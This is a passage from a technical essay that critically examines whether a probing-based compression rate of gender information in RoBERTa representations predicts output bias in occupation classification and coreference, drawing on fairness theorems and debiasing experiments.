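For biographies, the label is the gender of the person described, which comes from the pronouns. For WinoBias, it is the stereotypical gender of the profession, so "physician" counts as male in every sentence. On biographies, *C* therefore shows how easily a probe can tell women from men, while on WinoBias it shows how easily a probe can tell stereotypically female jobs from stereotypically male ones.

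| Measure | Correct answers for the task | Group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate or precision on biographies | Needed | Gender of each person |
| Separation and sufficiency on biographies | Needed | Gender of each person |
| Independence on biographies | Not needed | Gender of each person |
| Compression rate on biographies | Needed only to balance the probing set | Gender of each person |
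| Compression rate on WinoBias professions | Not needed | Stereotypical gender of each profession |

Even on biographies, the published rates depended indirectly on the correct occupations. Orgad and colleagues balanced the test set so that each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, which requires knowing the occupations. Without this step, a probe could predict gender well by recognizing occupations instead, guessing "female" for every nurse and "male" for every surgeon. A researcher who has gender labels but no occupation labels can balance the overall numbers of women and men, but the resulting *C* would partly measure how well the encoder represents occupations.

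Gender labels can be harder to get than task answers. A bank or a hospital, for example, may not have recorded the protected attribute, and the law may restrict its use. Some methods reduce bias during training without demographic labels, but computing *C* still requires them.

The compression rate therefore needs no fewer labels than independence, which compares the predictions for women with those for men. Anyone with gender labels and a finished classifier can measure independence directly from its outputs. The compression rate is more useful when there is no finished classifier, for instance when a developer plans to add a new classification layer to an existing encoder. How well it predicts biased outputs in that case depends on how much the new layer uses the gender information that a probe can extract.

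## Whether extractable information must lead to unequal treatment

Orgad and colleagues advise developers who are choosing between two models to trust the one with the lower compression rate. The advice makes sense if four assumptions are true:

1. A classification layer can't treat women and men unequally if the representation contains no gender information.
2. If the representation does contain gender information, the layer uses it.
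3. Using gender information makes treatment more unequal.
4. A low compression rate shows that the representation contains little gender information.

All four are partly true, but each one needs conditions that real models may not meet.

### If a representation contains no gender information

A classification layer knows nothing about a person except the representation. Gender *G* can therefore affect the prediction *Ŷ* only through the representation *R*. Mutual information, written *I*, is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. According to the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, no calculation on *R* can add information about *G*:

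$$I(G;\hat{Y})\le I(G;R)$$

If *R* contains no information about gender, neither do the predictions, however complicated the layer is. The layer therefore assigns each label to the same share of women and men, which is the independence criterion.

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) derives a limit on how unequal decisions can be when a representation reveals a little about group membership. In its example, a credit bureau cleans data, a bank uses the cleaned data to approve loans, and a regulator wants a guarantee that holds for any decision rule the bank might choose. Suppose the best possible predictor of gender from the cleaned data has an error rate of *e*, taken as the average of its error rates for women and men. The approval rates for women and men can then differ by at most 1 − 2*e*, which is 40 percentage points if *e* is 30%. The bank could reach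 this limit by approving everyone the predictor classes as male.

A second version of the theorem is closer to the compression rate. It uses *H*(*G*|*R*), the average uncertainty about gender, in bits, that remains for someone who knows the representation. With equal numbers of women and men, it becomes

$$\text{gap}\le 1-2\,h^{-1}\big(H(G\mid R)\big),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

*h*(*p*) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, and *h*⁻¹ finds the *p* (up to one half) that has a given uncertainty. The theorem guarantees a gap of at most 10 points only if the representation leaves at least *h*(0.45) = 0.993 bits of uncertainty about gender. Even a perfect probe would then have a compression rate of no more than 1.007. The rate reported for scrubbed biographies corresponds to a codelength of 0.59 bits per label. If that were the remaining uncertainty,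 the theorem would allow a gap of 72 points. The guarantee is therefore useful only for representations with almost no gender information.

Even a tiny amount of extractable information about gender can be enough to exclude women completely from a rare outcome. Suppose a representation can't distinguish 1,000 women from 1,000 men, except that 20 of the men share a vector that no one else has. The compression rate can't be much above 1.01, but a layer that shortlists only people with that vector accepts 2% of the men and none of the women. McNamara and colleagues also bound the ratio between the two acceptance rates, but their bound depends on the most revealing value of the representation. The compression rate can't provide that guarantee because it is an average over everyone. This matters for the rarer occupations in *Bias in Bios*, such as rapper.

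### What separation and sufficiency require

Separation compares women and men who have the same true occupation. To guarantee it, the representation must reveal nothing about gender among surgeons and nothing among non-surgeons. A representation can fail this condition even if it reveals nothing about gender overall, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) show with a small example in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Suppose half of the women and half of the men are qualified for a job. The representation is a single digit, which is 1 for qualified women and unqualified men and 0 for everyone else. Half of each gender has a 1, so the digit reveals nothing about gender. A layer that accepts everyone with a 1 therefore satisfies independence, but it accepts all the qualified women and none of the qualified men, along with all the unqualified men and none of the unqualified women, so separation fails as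 badly as it can. Sufficiency fails too, since every accepted woman is qualified and no accepted man is.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, argued that on balanced data a representation without a protected attribute guarantees separation as well as independence. The data in the one-digit example are balanced, so the argument must also require that the attribute be unpredictable from the representation and the correct answer together.

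If surgeons are more common among men, independence and separation conflict. Suppose 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men are surgeons, and a classifier satisfies independence by labelling 30 of each as surgeons. At best, it finds all 20 female surgeons, wrongly labels 10 other women as surgeons, and misses 10 male surgeons. The true positive rate is then 100% for women and 75% for men, which violates separation. For tasks with two answers, He and colleagues prove that if the correct answer is associated with gender and the representation contains no gender information, any prediction that is at all useful violates separation.

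*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) shows that sufficiency is even harder to guarantee, using a classifier that gives everyone the same label. For example, a layer can label everyone a surgeon whatever the representation contains. In the same group of people, this label would be right for 20% of the women and 40% of the men. So no representation can guarantee sufficiency for every possible layer unless women and men are equally likely to be surgeons.

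Orgad and colleagues avoid these conflicts by testing on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. On such data, all three criteria must hold if the representation contains no information about gender within any occupation. But the compression rate comes from one probe for all occupations, so a rate of 1 wouldn't rule out a case like the one-digit example. Separate probes for each occupation could detect it.

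### Information that a layer may or may not use

Gender information in the representation doesn't have to affect the predictions. Suppose the representation has two coordinates, a gender value *g* (+1 for men and −1 for women) and a skill score *s*. The scores of women and men follow the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and everyone with a score above 0 is qualified. The classification layer accepts a person if *s* + *wg* is above 0, where *w* is the weight on gender.

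| Weight on gender (*w*) | Qualified women accepted | Qualified men accepted | Unqualified women accepted | Unqualified men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| 2 | 5% | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| −0.5 | 100% | 62% | 38% | 0% |

A probe can predict gender perfectly from *g*, so the compression rate is close to its ceiling of 50 in all four rows. The probe does not use *w*, which determines the size of the bias and whom it favours. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) likewise argues that a model's associations between protected attributes and loaded words can be independent of the fairness of its performance.

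The training data determine *w*. Suppose a layer has to tell surgeons from nurses, and the text is equally informative about women and men. Women make up 15% of the surgeons and 91% of the nurses in *Bias in Bios*. For two people with otherwise identical biographies, the odds of being a surgeon are then

$$\frac{0.85/0.09}{0.15/0.91}\approx 57$$

times higher for the man. A layer that minimizes its training loss will learn this factor, which corresponds to a weight of about 2 on *g* if the layer's score is the logarithm of the odds. If every occupation in the training data has equal numbers of women and men, the factor is 1 and the best weight is 0. With a frozen encoder, the compression rate is the same either way.

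Fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so the data can affect both what the representation contains and how the layer uses it. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) analyse an idealized form of training that keeps everything useful for predicting the labels and discards the rest. They prove that the resulting representation contains group information only if it helps to predict the training labels. If real training worked like this, any gender information in a representation would be useful for predicting the labels, and the compression rate should predict bias well.

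Real encoders seem to keep much information that the task doesn't need. Orgad and colleagues report a compression rate of 4.12 after fine-tuning on the original biographies and 3.57 after fine-tuning on a gender-balanced subset. Balancing removes the main reason to use gender, though not necessarily every reason, since women and men in the same occupation may describe their work differently. Yet gender remained almost as easy to extract.

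Using gender can also make treatment more equal. Suppose the biographies understate women's skill, so that women are qualified if their score is above −0.5 and men if it is above 0. A layer that ignores gender and accepts everyone above 0 accepts all the qualified men but only 72% of the qualified women. A layer that can use gender can apply the right threshold to each group and classify everyone correctly.

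Lechner and colleagues distinguish between malicious users, who look for a way to discriminate, and accuracy-driven users, who only want correct predictions. Adding a feature to the representation never makes discrimination harder for a malicious user. For an accuracy-driven user, the same feature can widen the gap in error rates between groups in one context and narrow it in another. The compression rate is more relevant to malicious users, because it indicates what someone could do with the representation. Most developers are accuracy-driven, and ordinary training optimizes for accuracy.

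### Why a low rate does not prove absence

A high compression rate does prove that gender information is present. As Voita and Titov explain, no code can on average use fewer bits per label than the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. The saving in codelength is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information. With equal numbers of women and men, this means

$$I(G;R)\ge 1-\frac{1}{C}$$

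Encoder A in the earlier worked example had a rate of 3.54, so its representations contained at least 0.72 of a possible 1 bit of information about each person's gender. A rate of 1 gives a lower bound of zero, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

The guarantees of McNamara and colleagues limit unequal treatment only if *H*(*G*|*R*) is high, and showing that requires a lower bound. The codelength gives only an upper bound, because a better probe might always extract more information about *G* from *R*.

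A probe might miss information because it can detect only certain patterns. Suppose women's representations lie at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product of the two coordinates is 1 for women and −1 for men, and a small network with a hidden layer could learn this. But no straight line separates the women from the men, so a linear probe can do no better than assign everyone a probability of 50%. McNamara and colleagues warn that a user who cares only about the task has an incentive to test a representation with a weak learner, because the representation will then look fair.

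A probe can also find the pattern but give the correct labels too little probability. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a classifier that is always right but gives the correct label a probability only slightly above one half. At 51%, encoding each label would take 0.97 bits, so the compression rate would be only 1.03 despite 100% accuracy. Further training would normally raise these probabilities, but stopping training early or strongly restricting the probe's weights could leave a milder form of the problem.

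### Linear probes and linear classification layers

Researchers have used linear guardedness to study whether patterns that only a nonlinear probe can find matter when the classification layer is linear. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as linearly guarded against an attribute if no linear predictor of the attribute does better than a constant guess, for a broad class of loss functions. For gender, this is true exactly when women and men have the same average representation. The four points above meet this condition, since both averages are (0, 0).

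The data-processing inequality applies to the best possible predictor and can fail when the probe has to be linear, so it doesn't settle the question. A representation is linearly guarded if no linear probe can predict gender from it. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that when a task has only two answers, a linear layer's answers don't reveal gender if the representation is guarded, under a simplifying assumption about the probabilities that models can output. Such a layer divides the space with a single flat boundary, so guessing gender from its answer means using that boundary as a linear gender probe, and no such probe works on a guarded representation.

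They also prove a version for accuracy. If women and men are equally common and the best linear probe has an accuracy of 50% plus *ε*, the rates at which a linear layer with two answers accepts women and men differ by at most 2*ε*. If the 68.8% accuracy reported for scrubbed biographies is the best a linear probe can do, these rates could differ by up to 38 points. For the original biographies, with an accuracy of 90.7%, the limit is 81 points.

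The protection disappears with more than two answers, because the layer then picks the highest of several scores, and picking the highest is not a linear operation. The four points are enough to show this. Let *a* and *b* be the two coordinates, and suppose a layer computes these scores:

| Person at (*a*, *b*) | Nurse: *a* + *b* | Teacher: −*a* − *b* | Surgeon: *a* − *b* | Lawyer: −*a* + *b* | Prediction |
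|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman at (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Nurse |
| Woman at (−1, −1) | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Teacher |
| Man at (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | Surgeon |
| Man at (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | Lawyer |

If the four points are equally common, each of the four scores averages 0 for both women and men, so the scores pass the linear test. Yet the layer never predicts that a woman is a surgeon or that a man is a nurse, and anyone can tell the gender from the predicted occupation. A linear probe with a compression rate of 1 would not have revealed either fact.

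Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such leaks in biographies after removing linearly readable gender information from BERT's representations. They could build layers with four to eight outputs in which the selected output revealed gender almost completely, but they trained those outputs to reveal gender rather than predict occupations. In their tests with pairs of occupations, classifiers trained to predict occupation leaked much less. The theorem therefore shows that a linear probe isn't a sufficient safeguard for a classifier with 28 occupations, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces the leak.

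### Guarantees when the population changes

The theorems of McNamara and colleagues apply to a single population whose distribution is known. In practice, researchers have to estimate the distribution from samples, and the paper leaves guarantees for finite samples to future work. Lechner and colleagues show that no guarantee can cover every population. For any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others, there is a population in which it accepts nearly everyone from one group and nearly no one from the other, provided that both groups have members. In the example with skill scores, even a layer that ignores gender would produce this gap if a job advertisement attracted only qualified men and unqualified women. The compression rate would also change, because a probe could now predict gender from the skill score. Both the compression rate and the output gap therefore depend on the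 population as well as the representation.

The same paper has a second impossibility result, for two different tasks in the same population. If women and men differ in how often the correct answer is positive on either task, no representation can allow perfect predictions on both tasks and also guarantee equal error rates for every classifier. This is because someone could use the perfect classifier for one task to make decisions on the other, and its error rates would have to be equal there too. A developer who shares an encoder for unspecified future tasks can't promise equal error rates on all of them.

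Jones and colleagues add that removing group information can't improve accuracy if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. Under their assumptions, either ordinary training would ignore the information anyway, or removing it also removes something useful for the task. Removal can improve accuracy only if the link between group and label weakens or disappears outside the training data.

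None of these results implies that output bias should rise linearly with the compression rate. At the rates that Orgad and colleagues report for biographies, gaps could be very large or absent. If the two are correlated, the cause must be how the classification layers were trained. Gender is similarly useful for prediction in all layers trained on the same skewed data, so layers whose encoders make gender easier to extract should show larger gaps. When some layers are trained on balanced data and others on skewed data, the usefulness of gender varies, and this can easily outweigh the differences between encoders.

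## Compression and output bias in fine-tuned models

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the same encoder many times on altered versions of the training data, then compared each model's compression rate with the bias in its outputs. Some alterations hide gender but leave it useful for predicting the answer, while others keep gender visible but make it useless for prediction. The compression rate followed output bias closely among coreference models, but mostly didn't among occupation classifiers.

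### The training strategies

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an encoder with about 120 million parameters. For each task, they trained 40 models, ten with ordinary fine-tuning and ten with each of three debiasing strategies, varying the random seed. They then trained a linear probe on each model's representations to compute *C*.

They changed the biographies in three ways:

- Oversampling repeats biographies of the less common gender in each occupation until the numbers match. Only 9% of the nurses are men, so each male nurse's biography appears about ten times.
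- Subsampling drops biographies of the more common gender instead. Out of every 100 nurses, 9 men and 9 women remain.
- Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she" and "Mr" but leaves the numbers of women and men as they were.

The coreference models were trained on OntoNotes 5.0, a collection of about 625,000 sentences, and Orgad and colleagues tested them on WinoBias. Zhao and colleagues had found that more than 80% of the people OntoNotes mentions with a gendered pronoun are male, and that mentions of men are more than twice as likely to include a job title. To counter this, they added a copy of every text with the genders swapped, so that "she" becomes "he" and "mother" becomes "father", and anonymized the texts by replacing names with placeholders such as "E1". Without the placeholders, swapping would turn "John went to his house" into "John went to her house", where "her"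 no longer sensibly refers to John. "E1 went to her house" avoids this problem. Orgad and colleagues tested anonymization and gender-swapped copies both separately and together.

### Occupation prediction

The table gives averages over ten models, with the standard deviation for *C*. The fourth column is the Pearson correlation between each occupation's gap in true positive rates and its share of women.

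| Strategy | *C* | True positive gaps, sum | True positive gaps, correlation | False positive gaps, sum | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 ± 1.24 | 2.39 | 0.76 | 0.075 | 9.45 | 86.1% |
| Oversampling | 8.52 ± 2.35 | 2.15 | 0.73 | 0.085 | 8.32 | 85.2% |
| Subsampling | 3.57 ± 1.52 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 0.030 | 1.22 | 86.1% |
| Scrubbing | 1.70 ± 0.14 | 2.02 | 0.70 | 0.057 | 4.93 | 85.1% |

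Without debiasing, the absolute gaps in true positive rates sum to 2.39, an average of 8.5 percentage points across the 28 occupations. Subsampling lowers the average to 5.7 points. Even a perfectly fair classifier would not reach zero, because some groups are tiny. The test set contains only about 35 female rappers, for example, so chance alone would often produce a gap of several points for that occupation.

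Scrubbed models had a lower compression rate than subsampled models, but the subsampled models had less output bias on all nine metrics that Orgad and colleagues measured. A developer who chose between the two methods by compression rate would therefore choose the one with more biased outputs. The rate is also misleading for oversampling, which doubled *C* but reduced output bias on seven metrics (significantly on four), left one unchanged and increased only the sum of false positive gaps.

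Subsampling reduces output bias because gender then does little to help the classification layer make predictions. But the training loss doesn't penalize the encoder for keeping gender information that the layer doesn't use. The compression rate, *C*, falls from 10.12 in the pre-trained encoder to about 4 after fine-tuning on either the original or the subsampled biographies.

Orgad and colleagues confirmed that the classification layer alone can produce the improvement by freezing the pre-trained encoder and training only that layer on top of it. The correlation between true positive gaps and the share of women was 0.84 with the original biographies and 0.16 with subsampled ones. *C* was 10.12 in both cases because the encoder was the same.

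The results with the frozen encoder may also explain why oversampling disappoints. Training only the linear layer on oversampled biographies halved the sum of true positive gaps, from 3.09 to 1.55, while fine-tuning the whole model on them lowered it by only a tenth. A full network can probably memorize a few male nurses whose biographies appear ten times in every pass over the data, so training on them does little to weaken its association of nursing with women. A linear layer has far less capacity to memorize. Orgad and colleagues similarly suspect that repeated examples lead the model to learn correlations with gender. Memorizing individual people might also explain the higher *C*, since names and pronouns help to tell them apart, but no experiment tested this.

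Compression rates varied a lot between individual models. Subsampling lowered the average *C* by 0.55, which is less than half the standard deviation among models trained without debiasing, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, someone who trained one model of each kind would find a lower *C* in the model without debiasing about four times in ten, and could draw the wrong conclusion about the encoders.

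Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, ran a similar experiment with RoBERTa-base on 10,000 biographies from five medical occupations. They measured probe accuracy instead of compression, and trained the probe on people from five other occupations so that it couldn't use what the model had learned about medical jobs. Oversampling raised the probe's accuracy from 93.2% to 96.6%, while replacing gendered words and names with neutral ones lowered it to 65.4%. Both changes match the pattern in *C*. But the difference in F1 between women and men grew from 2.0 points to 3.7 with oversampling and to 4.2 with neutral words, so the output gap was largest in the models from which gender was hardest to extract. These gaps are imprecise because the test set had 1,000 biographies and probably only about 20 male nurses, but they don't support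 the idea that outputs are fairer when gender is harder to extract.

### Gender cues that remain after scrubbing

Scrubbing removes the most obvious clues to gender, but a probe still identified gender correctly for 68.8% of the scrubbed biographies, compared with 90.7% of the originals. De-Arteaga and colleagues found much the same before RoBERTa existed, even with a simple classifier that used only which words occur in a biography.

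To find the remaining clues, Orgad and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict gender from the words in scrubbed biographies. They deleted the ten most telling words for each gender, trained it again, and repeated the process. The words that pointed to women included "husband", "women", "children", "families" and "nurse". Those that pointed to men included "chief", "computer", "software", "sports" and "theory". (Their description of scrubbing lists "husband" among the deleted terms, but it evidently survived. It isn't on the original list of De-Arteaga and colleagues.)

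Many of these words reflect the occupations that women and men tend to have, so Orgad and colleagues repeated the procedure on nurses alone. "Husband", "women" and "midwife" then pointed to female nurses, and "emergency", "forces", "mental" and "president" to male ones. Deleting every such word would be impractical, and many of them give legitimate information about a person's work. For example, a nurse would want a recruiter to know about service in the armed forces or work in an emergency department.

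A model can use words such as "women" as substitutes for the pronouns that scrubbing removes. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a neural network predicting occupations paid more attention to "women" after they had trained it on scrubbed text. Nursing is also still 91% female after scrubbing, so any remaining clue to gender helps predict the occupation. This explains why scrubbed models have the lowest *C* but still show gaps that correlate with the share of women in each occupation at 0.70.

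It's also unclear how much of the low rate is due to the encoder. Orgad and colleagues compare the accuracy of 68.8% with the result on "the original, non-scrubbed data", which suggests that the probe for scrubbed models received scrubbed biographies. In that case, part of the reduction in *C* comes from words missing from the input, and the rate could be higher on ordinary text. This is a concern because, in a test by De-Arteaga and colleagues, a network trained on scrubbed biographies placed more attention on "she" than a network trained on biographies that included the word.

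### Coreference resolution

The F1 difference in this table is the gap, in points, between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The last column shows how well the models resolve coreference in ordinary text from OntoNotes.

| Strategy | *C* | F1 difference | True positive gaps, sum | True positive gaps, correlation | Sufficiency | F1 on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 ± 0.10 | 6.63 | 4.88 | 0.65 | 8.68 | 76.4 |
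| Anonymization | 2.07 ± 0.10 | 7.26 | 4.87 | 0.71 | 8.82 | 76.5 |
| Gender-swapped copies | 1.50 ± 0.08 | 2.30 | 2.04 | 0.61 | 1.67 | 77.2 |
| Both | 1.54 ± 0.10 | 2.42 | 2.01 | 0.63 | 1.56 | 77.2 |

Gender-swapped copies cut the F1 difference by about two thirds and lowered *C* by about a quarter. They also slightly improved performance on ordinary text. Anonymization alone raised *C* a little, and the small rise in the F1 difference wasn't statistically significant.

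Zhao and colleagues had found a similar pattern in an older neural system, where adding gender-swapped copies reduced the F1 difference more than anonymization did. On sentences where only world knowledge helps, anonymization reduced the difference from 26.6 to 21.3 points, and adding the copies then reduced it to 5.9. On sentences where grammar also helps, anonymization increased the difference from 13.5 to 16.1 points, and adding the copies then reduced it to 2.8.

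Gender-swapped copies lowered the compression rate in coreference, while subsampling hardly changed it in occupation prediction. This is probably because the pre-trained encoder differs in how much the probe can extract for each task. For biographies, the probe predicts a person's gender, which is very easy to extract from the pre-trained encoder (*C* = 10.12). Fine-tuning would have to remove that information, and training on balanced data doesn't require this. For WinoBias, the probe predicts whether a profession is stereotypically male or female, and a linear probe finds no usable pattern in the pre-trained encoder (*C* = 0.96). Any pattern it finds later must have become extractable during fine-tuning, so the training data have much more influence on the result. If this is right, balancing the data can limit how extractable a stereotype becomes, but it isn't enough to erase gender information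 that is already easy to extract.

### How closely compression rate fits output bias

For each output metric, Orgad and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models, with one point per model, and reported R². They did the same for CEAT, the older measure based on distances between vectors. These are the results before they retrained the classification layers:

| Output metric | Biographies: *C* | Biographies: CEAT | Coreference: *C* | Coreference: CEAT |
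|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 difference | – | – | 0.821 | 0.246 |
| True positive gaps, sum | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.817 | 0.297 |
| False positive gaps, sum | 0.353 | 0.079 | 0.844 | 0.263 |
| Precision gaps, sum | 0.150 | 0.031 | 0.817 | 0.296 |
| Independence | 0.251 | 0.050 | 0.778 | 0.355 |
| Separation | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.835 | 0.261 |
| Sufficiency | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.825 | 0.287 |
| True positive gaps, correlation | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.222 | 0.008 |
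| False positive gaps, correlation | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| Precision gaps, correlation | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.223 | 0.009 |

For biographies, *C* accounts for at most about a third of the variation in any metric and almost none in several. The highest value, 0.353 for false positive gaps, is due in large part to oversampling, which raised both *C* and these gaps. Subsampling weakens most of the other relationships because it lowers output bias without lowering *C* much.

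For coreference, *C* accounts for 78 to 84% of the variation in the F1 difference and the summed metrics. These seven results are not independent, because the metrics tend to rise and fall together. In a WinoBias sentence, a system that fails to link the pronoun to the right profession will often link it to the wrong one. The sums of true positive and precision gaps have the same R² to three decimal places.

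### The comparison with CEAT

CEAT did worse than *C* on every summed metric. For biographies, its average effect sizes barely differed between strategies, at 0.22 without debiasing, 0.29 with oversampling, 0.22 with subsampling and 0.23 with scrubbing. For coreference, the averages were 0.35 without debiasing, 0.31 with anonymization, 0.27 with gender-swapped copies and 0.25 with both. All these averages are below 0.5, the conventional threshold for a medium effect, even though the models' outputs were clearly biased.

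For coreference, a straight line through the four pairs of averages gives CEAT an R² of about 0.75 for the F1 difference, against 0.25 for individual models. CEAT therefore seems to detect the effect of gender-swapped copies, but its scores vary so much between random seeds that one model's score is not very informative. With only four averages, the 0.75 could easily be due to chance.

Orgad and colleagues suggest that *C* does better because it uses the task's own texts instead of Reddit sentences and focuses more narrowly on gender. The choice of text can matter. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that bias probes that were perfect on artificial test sentences had an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text, where guessing would score 0.5.

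For coreference, the match between *C* and the output metrics is especially close, because the probe sorts professions into stereotypically male and female ones and the F1 difference depends on how much the model relies on that same classification. A measure designed around the task did better than a generic one, but the comparison doesn't show whether the advantage comes from the compression method or from the choice of texts and labels. Computing CEAT on WinoBias sentences, or *C* on Reddit sentences, would help separate these explanations.

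### Why the Pearson metrics fail

The metrics in the last three rows of the R² table measure how closely the gaps follow the share of women in each occupation. *C* predicts these metrics poorly even for coreference, where it predicts the sums well.

Orgad and colleagues attribute this to the statistics behind the metrics. The share of women in each profession comes from the training data for biographies, but from US labour statistics for WinoBias, and these may differ from the shares in OntoNotes. They could not replace the labour statistics with figures from OntoNotes because it mentions each profession too rarely. Instead, they recalculated the biography metrics with US labour statistics, leaving out six occupations they couldn't match. The relationship between *C* and the true positive metric disappeared. After they retrained the classification layers, the relationship with the false positive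 metric became negative. They concluded that Pearson metrics are less reliable because these metrics depend heavily on the reference statistics.

This is a good reason for caution, but it can't be the whole explanation. Before retraining, R² for the biography metrics was below 0.05 even with statistics from the training data, so using labour statistics could have weakened the relationship only slightly.

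A simpler explanation for coreference is that a Pearson correlation ignores the size of the gaps. Gender-swapped copies reduced the sum of true positive gaps from 4.88 to 2.04, but the remaining gaps followed the share of women almost as closely, and the correlation fell only from 0.65 to 0.61. The strategies barely differ on the correlation. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, nearly four fifths of its variation is between models trained with the same strategy, so a measure that mainly distinguishes strategies could not predict it well.

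For biographies, subsampling lowered the sum of true positive gaps by a third and their Pearson correlation with the share of women by more than half. The subsampled models still perform differently for women and men in many occupations, but the differences follow existing imbalances much less closely. *C* barely changes with subsampling, so it does not reflect this improvement.

### Forty models but only four strategies

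Each R² value for coreference is based on 40 models, but these are four groups of ten, and the models within each group differ only in their random seed. Repeating the training with different seeds shows how much the results vary, but it doesn't test more debiasing strategies. The R² values are therefore weaker evidence than the number of models suggests about whether strategies that lower *C* also lower output bias.

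The published averages allow a regression with one point per strategy:

| Strategy | Average *C* | Average F1 difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapped copies | 1.502 | 2.302 |
| Both | 1.540 | 2.422 |
| None | 1.984 | 6.631 |
| Anonymization | 2.073 | 7.256 |

The best-fitting straight line has an R² of about 0.998, and an increase of 0.1 in *C* goes with an increase of 0.9 points in the F1 difference. However, the points form two tight clusters, with both strategies that use gender-swapped copies at the lower left of the graph and both strategies without them at the upper right. Two tight clusters behave much like two points, which a straight line always fits perfectly. The only firm conclusion is that adding gender-swapped copies lowered both quantities.

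A rule that doesn't use the representations predicts output bias just as well. It predicts an F1 difference of 2.4 points for every model trained with gender-swapped copies and 6.9 points for every other model. On the averages, this rule has an R² of 0.990. Based on the published standard deviations, it would account for about 90% of the variation across the 40 individual models, compared with 82% for *C*. Anyone who knows how a model was trained therefore learns little more about its output bias from the compression rate.

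The same figures show that differences between seeds contribute little to the overall correlation. If *C* and the F1 difference were unrelated among models trained with the same strategy, the R² across all 40 models would still be about 0.80 because the clusters are far apart. The reported value is 0.821, which leaves room for only a weak correlation within strategies, of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A developer who trains ten models in the same way and picks the one with the lowest *C* therefore has little reason to expect it to be the least biased.

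Significance tests depend heavily on what counts as an observation. If the 40 models are treated as independent observations, an R² above roughly 0.10 passes the usual 5% test, as four of the nine biography metrics do. If the four strategies are the observations, R² has to exceed 0.90, and none of the biography metrics comes close. Most of the variation in these metrics is also between strategies. The choice of strategy accounts for about 84% of the variation in the correlation between true positive gaps and the share of women, while *C* accounts for 5%. So the strategies clearly changed this aspect of output bias, but *C* didn't change with it.

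### Predicting the bias of a new model

R² measures how well a line fits the data used to draw it. Predicting results for other models is harder, and the two coreference clusters allow a rough test of this. A line through the two strategies without gender-swapped copies predicts F1 differences of 3.2 and 3.5 points for the two strategies with them, fairly close to the actual values of 2.3 and 2.4. But a line through the two strategies with gender-swapped copies predicts 3.8 and 4.1 points for the others, where the actual values are 6.6 and 7.3. The slope within each cluster depends on differences small enough to be due to chance, so even the better prediction may be luck.

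The line also gives implausible results outside the range of the data. For an encoder with the pre-trained model's *C* of 0.96, it predicts an F1 difference of −2.7, which would mean the system does better on anti-stereotypical sentences. It can't be applied to biographies, where the labels, texts and range of *C* are all different.

The results also may not apply to new encoders, because all 40 coreference models started from the same pre-trained RoBERTa. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) probed 25 BERT encoders whose pre-training differed only in the random seed. Their figures for gender in biographies imply compression rates from about 25 to 44. That range is wider than the difference between oversampling and scrubbing in the RoBERTa experiments, but it amounts to only the difference between 0.04 and 0.02 bits per label. A line fitted to *C* would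 turn this tiny difference into a large difference in predicted bias. Cao and colleagues compared 19 language models using other intrinsic measures, including CEAT, and found few reliable correlations with output bias. The RoBERTa experiments don't show whether *C* would have done better in that comparison.

Even within one encoder, *C* and output bias can move together without one causing the other. Adding gender-swapped copies changes the training data for both the encoder and the classification layer. The encoder may then make stereotypes harder to extract, while the classification layer independently learns to rely on them less. A regression on the finished models can't distinguish this from less biased representations causing less biased outputs.

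## Compression and output bias after the classification layer is retrained

Outputs can become fairer because the encoder changed, the classification layer changed, or both. To separate these effects, Orgad and colleagues froze encoders and trained new classification layers on them. If a layer trained on the original, biased data brings the unequal treatment back, the debiasing was superficial, meaning it reduced bias in the outputs but left the representations biased. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg had found a similar problem with static word embeddings in 2019, where several debiasing methods hid most of the bias instead of removing it.

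### Debiasing without changing the encoder

The earlier experiment with the frozen pre-trained RoBERTa showed that outputs can become much fairer without any change to the encoder. Orgad and colleagues trained the linear layer on the original biographies and with each debiasing strategy. These are the fuller results, with a *C* of 10.12 in every row:

| Training data for the layer | True positive gaps, sum | True positive gaps, correlation | False positive gaps, sum | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
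|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.09 | 0.839 | 0.087 | 12.02 | 82.4% |
| Oversampled | 1.55 | 0.443 | 0.041 | 2.11 | 81.5% |
| Subsampled | 1.62 | 0.158 | 0.027 | 1.48 | 83.1% |
| Scrubbed | 3.15 | 0.814 | 0.112 | 13.80 | 80.7% |

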